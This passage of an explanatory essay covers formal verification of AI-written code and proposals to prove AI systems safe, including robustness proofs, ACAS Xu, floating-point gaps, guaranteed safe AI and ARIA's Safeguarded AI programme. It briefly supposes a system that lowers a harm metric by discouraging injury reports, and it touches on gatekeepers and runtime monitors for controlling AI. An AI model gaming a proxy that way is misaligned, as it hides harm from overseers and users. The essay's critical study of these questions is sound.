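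One of the bugs was in a function for derangements, which are rearrangements that leave no item in its original place. The code compared each candidate with a sorted copy of the list instead of the list itself. The specification requires only that everything the function accepts be a derangement, so a function that accepts nothing would satisfy it. The researchers deliberately made the specification this weak, and it still catches the bug. However, they wrote it knowing what the bug was, and they chose the six examples from about twenty attempts. Someone who doesn't know about a bug may not think to specify the property it violates.

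They also discuss the worry about a model writing both the specification and the proof. They reply that a proof Lean accepts could give false assurance only if Lean's checker has an error, which is rare, or if the specification doesn't capture what was intended. So they want human experts to review each specification once, when they build a benchmark. This works less well for ordinary software, because every new feature needs a new specification.

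Lahiri's concern about scale applies here. If people can't review all the code that AI writes, they may not manage to review the specifications either. The median specification is 16 lines long in DafnyBench, a collection of mostly textbook programs, and 117 lines long in SWE-Proof, which comes from real software projects. A reviewer who skims those lines and relies on the word "verified" may be worse off than one who knows the code is unverified.

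Proofs that AI makes easy to produce seem most useful when the specification comes from an outside source, such as a published standard, or is simple enough to check at a glance, as with lean-zip's theorem that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. They are most likely to mislead when one model turns a vague request into a program, a specification and a proof, and the user sees only that the proof passed.

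### Specifications that people can approve

Several groups are trying to keep specifications readable for the people who have to approve them. TiCoder shows users examples to accept or reject instead of formulas. This suits users who know what they want but can't read logic, though their answers cover only the cases they are shown.

*Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents Astrogator, a system that checks AI-written scripts in Ansible, a language for configuring computers. Astrogator shows the user a formal statement worded much like English and, once the user has confirmed the statement, checks the script against it. On 21 tasks, it verified correct scripts in 83% of cases and identified incorrect ones in 92%. The statement can still leave things out. If the user asks for a file to be created without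 specifying who should own it, a script can match the approved statement and give the file to the wrong person.

A language designed for a single purpose can make the specification the only thing people need to read. 3DGen turns the English documents that define network message formats into descriptions in such a language, and a verified tool then generates the program that reads the messages. It has done this for 20 formats. Someone still has to compare each description with the English document.

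For larger programs, Lahiri suggests concentrating on class invariants, conditions that a data structure must always satisfy. One well-chosen invariant can replace hundreds of specifications of individual functions. He also wants tools to rank specifications by how many bugs each is likely to prevent, so that people spend their limited time on the important ones. TiCoder does this in a small way by asking only about inputs on which its candidate programs disagree. If every candidate contains the same misreading, TiCoder won't ask about it.

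## Proposals to prove AI systems safe

Verifiers can treat a program written by an AI model like any other code. Proving anything about the model itself is harder. A neural network multiplies and adds its inputs, layer after layer, using numbers called weights, which training has adjusted to fit examples. The whole calculation can be written as a formula, so proofs about it are possible. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes the usual task as automatically checking whether a network satisfies a formal safety property for all possible inputs. But finding a property worth proving is difficult, because people mostly train networks for tasks they can't specify.

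### Local robustness

Researchers have put much of their effort into a property called local robustness. A network f is locally robust at an input x, for a distance ε, if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within distance ε of x

For pictures, the distance is often the largest change in any one colour value. A photograph of a stop sign, 32 pixels by 32, consists of 3,072 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. If ε is 2, each number can take about five values, so the property covers roughly 10²¹⁴⁷ pictures, far too many to test them all.

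One way to prove the property is to limit how fast the network's scores can change. Suppose the network gives "stop sign" a score of 5.0 and no other label more than 3.8. Suppose also that someone has proved that no score changes by more than 0.2 when every colour value changes by at most 1. If every colour value changes by at most 2, each score then changes by at most 0.4. "Stop sign" still scores at least 4.6 and every other label at most 4.2, so the answer stays the same.

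Under this definition, robustness depends on whether the network's answers match each other, not on whether they are correct, so a network that answers "stop sign" to every picture is perfectly robust. If the network mistakes the stop sign for a speed limit sign, a proof of robustness shows that it makes the same mistake on all 10²¹⁴⁷ pictures.

Most changes that a driver would notice also fall outside ε. If the camera turns slightly, pixels at the edge of the sign switch from white to red, and their green values might drop from 250 to 40. Rain adds bright streaks. Researchers can instead prove robustness to a stated range of rotations, but they have to think of each kind of change and describe it mathematically. New kinds of objects are a worse problem. A network with no label for electric scooters has to give a scooter a wrong label, and that label may stay the same under every change within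 ε.

A network that can tell stop signs from speed limit signs can't be robust at every picture. It is robust at a picture if changing each colour value by at most 2 never changes its answer. But 128 such changes are enough to turn any picture into any other, so a network that was robust at every picture along the way would give the first and the last the same answer. A proof that a network is robust at 1,000 chosen photographs doesn't cover the next one the camera takes.

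### Aircraft on a collision course

Verifiers can prove more useful things when a network's inputs are physical quantities. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used their tool, Reluplex, to check experimental networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each of the 45 networks receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It then scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns left or right.

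Engineers can write "the other aircraft is close, straight ahead and coming towards us" as a few inequalities over those numbers. One property requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" when the two aircraft are between 1,500 and 1,800 feet apart and flying almost directly at each other at speeds of at least 980 and 960 feet per second. Katz and colleagues proved most of the properties they tried. While trying to prove another, they found a real fault in a network, a counterexample in which its advice broke the rule.

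Such a property can still be much weaker than it sounds. Aircraft approaching each other at 1,940 feet per second cover 1,800 feet in 0.93 seconds, so a turn would probably come too late. A proof that the system prevents collisions would also need domain assumptions about how accurate the sensors are, how quickly the aircraft turns and what the other aircraft does.

### Networks that round their numbers

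Many proofs about networks treat their numbers as ideal real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit format,

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

because 16,777,217 needs one more binary digit than the format has. With ideal numbers, both lines equal 1. If a network answers "stop sign" whenever this sum is more than 0.5, one can prove that it always gives that answer, yet a computer that adds in the first order never will.

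*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that verifiers described as sound are sound only for the full-precision model, not for the deployed network, which rounds its calculations. According to *TAO* (2025), the order of additions can also vary with the software, the chip and how the computer schedules its work, so the same network can give slightly different results from one run to the next. As with the binary search whose sum overflowed, the proof is valid, but the machine's arithmetic differs from what the proof assumes.

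Rounding errors are usually tiny and matter mainly when two scores are almost equal. But an attacker can look for those cases, or design a network so that they occur. In 2020 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard found pictures that changed a network's answer even though a verifier had certified that none existed.

A large enough margin between scores keeps rounding from changing the result. If rounding provably shifts each score by at most 0.01, the stop sign still scores at least 4.59 and everything else at most 4.21. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) covers proofs of this type, which limit how fast scores can change as the input changes. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tries general software verifiers on the network's actual code, an approach that had previously given mixed results. *TAO* describes a way to check a computation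 someone else ran, accepting any result within set error bounds for each operation instead of requiring identical digits.

### Pedestrians and harm

Nobody can write inequalities over colour values that pick out exactly the pictures containing a pedestrian. The formula would have to include someone in a wheelchair or a carnival costume and exclude a person on a poster. Engineers train a network on labelled photographs because they have no such formula, and the labels specify the right answer only for those photographs.

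In *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Sanjit Seshia and colleagues recommend specifying the whole system instead of the network. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper that Seshia also worked on, takes up this advice. It points out that one can formalise safety for a self-driving car even when one can't formalise correctness for its object detector.

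Suppose a car travels at 15 metres per second, takes half a second to react and then slows by 6 metres per second every second. It travels 7.5 metres while reacting and 18.75 while braking, so it needs 26.25 metres to stop. The requirement that it never hit a person standing in the road can then be stated in terms of positions and speeds, and a verifier can prove it by assuming that the detector always reports such a person from at least 27 metres away. The term "person" now appears in a domain assumption instead of the specification, and engineers have to support that assumption with tests. They can also tell which detector mistakes matter most. Missing someone 27 metres ahead could cause a collision, but mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist does no harm if the car still brakes.

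"Harm" is hard to define even for a whole system. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and on many facts about their situation, so the specification would need a very detailed model of the world. The rule could instead forbid only advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but it is also difficult to find out what a network believes. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm.

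Developers can substitute something measurable for harm, such as the number of users who report an injury. That number may follow harm quite closely until a system starts optimising to lower it, when the system may do so by discouraging reports. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. A slightly wrong specification is therefore more dangerous when the system it governs is good at planning.

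### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues still think that safety-critical AI systems need quantitative guarantees, because testers can't rule out dangerous inputs. ChatGPT's developers evaluated it for months, yet users bypassed its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory has since reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. But bridge builders also rely on load tests, so the comparison supports careful modelling more than it supports proof.

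Their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, has three components. A machine that makes DNA to order is one of their examples:

| Component | What it must supply | For the DNA machine | What a proof leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | The effects of each output, and how uncertain they are | How a sequence's structure relates to disease | Whether the model matches the world |
| Safety specification | Which effects are acceptable, and how likely a violation may be | A limit on the risk of harmful use | Whether it captures what people want |
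| Verifier | A proof, or a bound on the probability of a violation | Evidence that a sequence stays below the limit | Whether the real machine is the one in the proof |

The AI system can remain a black box. It proposes an output, and the verifier checks that output against the specification and the world model and releases it only if it passes. Nobody has to prove anything about billions of weights, but people have to rely heavily on the world model.

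Dalrymple and colleagues rank versions of each component by how much safety they would provide. The weaker world models include a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. Stronger ones include models that human experts have fully audited and models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics. The most ambitious specification would encode everything people might want in every context. For verifiers, they count a proven upper limit on the probability of failure as a strong guarantee, but they do not count a standardised set of tests as one.

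Smith's point about partial models therefore still applies, and Dalrymple and colleagues largely accept it. They want the world model to include an account of its own uncertainty, and they define safety relative to that model. They would even accept as a guarantee an estimated limit on the probability of harm, if the estimate would approach the truth given enough computing power, though many engineers would hesitate to call that a guarantee.

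### The case against

Other proponents have claimed more. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro titled their 2023 paper *Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people.) In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) says he likes formal verification and wants people to try it among other methods, but that many papers substantially over-claim.

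Critics point out that neither drones nor self-driving cars come with a proof that they can't crash, even though people would pay a great deal for such a proof for a drone and self-driving cars have attracted enormous investment. When engineers use formal methods on vehicles, they prove properties of the software or of approximate models of the surroundings.

The DNA machine shows how much a world model might need to contain. Proving that an unfamiliar virus is harmless would require predicting what it does in a human body. In 2022 biologists simulated about 20 minutes in the life of a single cell with an unusually small set of genes. A person has tens of trillions of more complicated cells, and some diseases take years to develop. Even a perfect model would need accurate data about the body's starting state. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that physics alone can't determine whether a molecule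 is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

It is easier to specify that a program is safe from attack than that it will not harm others. A verifier can describe attacks on a program by listing the inputs it could receive. To prove that the program never damages another system, the verifier would have to describe every system it might reach, including their undiscovered bugs.

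A customer who receives a proof about a chatbot can't tell over the internet whether the chatbot they are using is the one the proof describes. With a physical machine, someone would have to keep inspecting the hardware. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann treats this as an open problem and suggests drawing on existing work in cryptography and supply-chain security.

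### The replies

Dalrymple and colleagues reply to the complaint about complexity that a verifier can take errors in the world model into account. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the system is safe for n steps according to the model, the system is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose ε is 1 in 10,000 and the system takes one step a second. The bound is 90% after 1,000 steps (about 17 minutes) and 37% after 10,000 steps (less than three hours). A long guarantee therefore requires an extremely small ε. But one can't prove a value for ε, because it describes how the model relates to the world. Engineers have to estimate it from experience, which is least useful when an AI system is doing something new or an attacker is looking for the model's mistakes.

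Another reply is to use conservative models, which allow for more than will actually happen. People are too complicated to predict, so the model can specify a set of things they might do, and the verifier must prove safety for all of them. The car in the example takes three seconds to stop. If the model lets a pedestrian walk in any direction at up to 3 metres per second, the car must allow for anyone within 9 metres of its path. If the model allows for sprinters at 10 metres per second, the distance becomes 30 metres, and the car could hardly drive through a city.

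Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow. A dangerous system needs to understand the world well enough to find one plan that works, whereas a verifier has to rule out every harmful plan. The system's understanding might also be stored in weights that nobody can interpret.

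They argue more convincingly that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit, so regulators and the public can examine them. That is a good reason to write world models, but it doesn't show that anyone can write an adequate one for a chatbot.

Narrower goals avoid much of the difficulty. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, AI chips that work only in certain places, and DNA synthesis machines that can't make certain pathogens. Blocking certain pathogens is much easier than their example of limiting all harmful use, because a program can compare each order with a list of known sequences, and verifiers can prove that it rejects every match. Biologists still have to decide what goes on the list, and the proof doesn't cover pathogens missing from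 it.

A runtime monitor can help when the world model fails. It compares sensor readings with the model's predictions and hands control to a simpler backup system if they disagree. Switching off an AI can be unsafe while it is driving a car, so the backup must be able to stop the car. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a backup with fewer safety rules and fewer assumptions about its surroundings. This arrangement still depends on assumptions, as in Jackson's hotel lift, and it helps most when mistakes show up early and are still reversible. For example, a monitor can't do much about harmful DNA that has already left the laboratory.

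Critics also doubt that AI will help much with modelling, even if it becomes very good at proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help with specifications as well as proofs, by suggesting and criticising specifications and by finding cases where two candidates differ. AI systems have since become good at proofs, but they have had mixed results writing specifications, even for small programs.

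### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the largest test of these ideas described here, a £59 million programme that began in mid-2024 and is due to end in 2027. Dalrymple was its first director, and Nora Ammann succeeded him. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would persuade people to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks what it does.

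The programme changed direction in late 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he would probably have chosen none of the teams applying to develop specialised AI. General models were improving so fast that he expected them to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work into tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

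ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that the agency also cancelled a planned second round of projects on software that controls physical processes, and turned to cybersecurity instead. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure. A firewall's specification is mostly about messages, so it needs a much simpler world model than a power grid's specification does. ARIA's stated reasons for the change were speed and urgency, but the new focus is close to what critics of the broader proposals had recommended. Ammann still lists energy, transport and medical devices as later goals.

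The cybersecurity work has a good precedent in the HACMS programme, where verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a helicopter that carries a crew. ARIA's 2026 funding call also invites teams to attack security-critical systems, which should help expose false assumptions in the proofs. By September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* listed some theoretical projects as closed and others as active, while funding for cybersecurity remained open.

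These are mostly proofs about ordinary software, even if AI writes them. The same is true of the proofs in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), which cover security properties of 123 open-source libraries. ARIA's example of work closer to the original plan is a project on pharmaceutical supply chains. The team has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models, and it is now working with companies. ARIA's description gives no measured results.

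Ammann expects that as AI produces more proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme therefore also funds tools to help people examine specifications, and research on whose preferences the specifications should reflect. For scientific models of climate and epidemics, for example, she suggests that verifiers may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. Smith thought consistency was all that a correctness proof could show.

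Some proponents would replace the neural network with a program that can be verified. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a toy example in which a network learned to add numbers. An automated method extracted a Python program from the network, and the researchers used Dafny, a language for verified software, to prove that the program adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training set. The proof covers only the extracted program, so a user has to run that instead of the network. Addition also has an exact definition to check the program against. For a readable program extracted from a network that recognises pedestrians, a verifier would still need a definition of a pedestrian.
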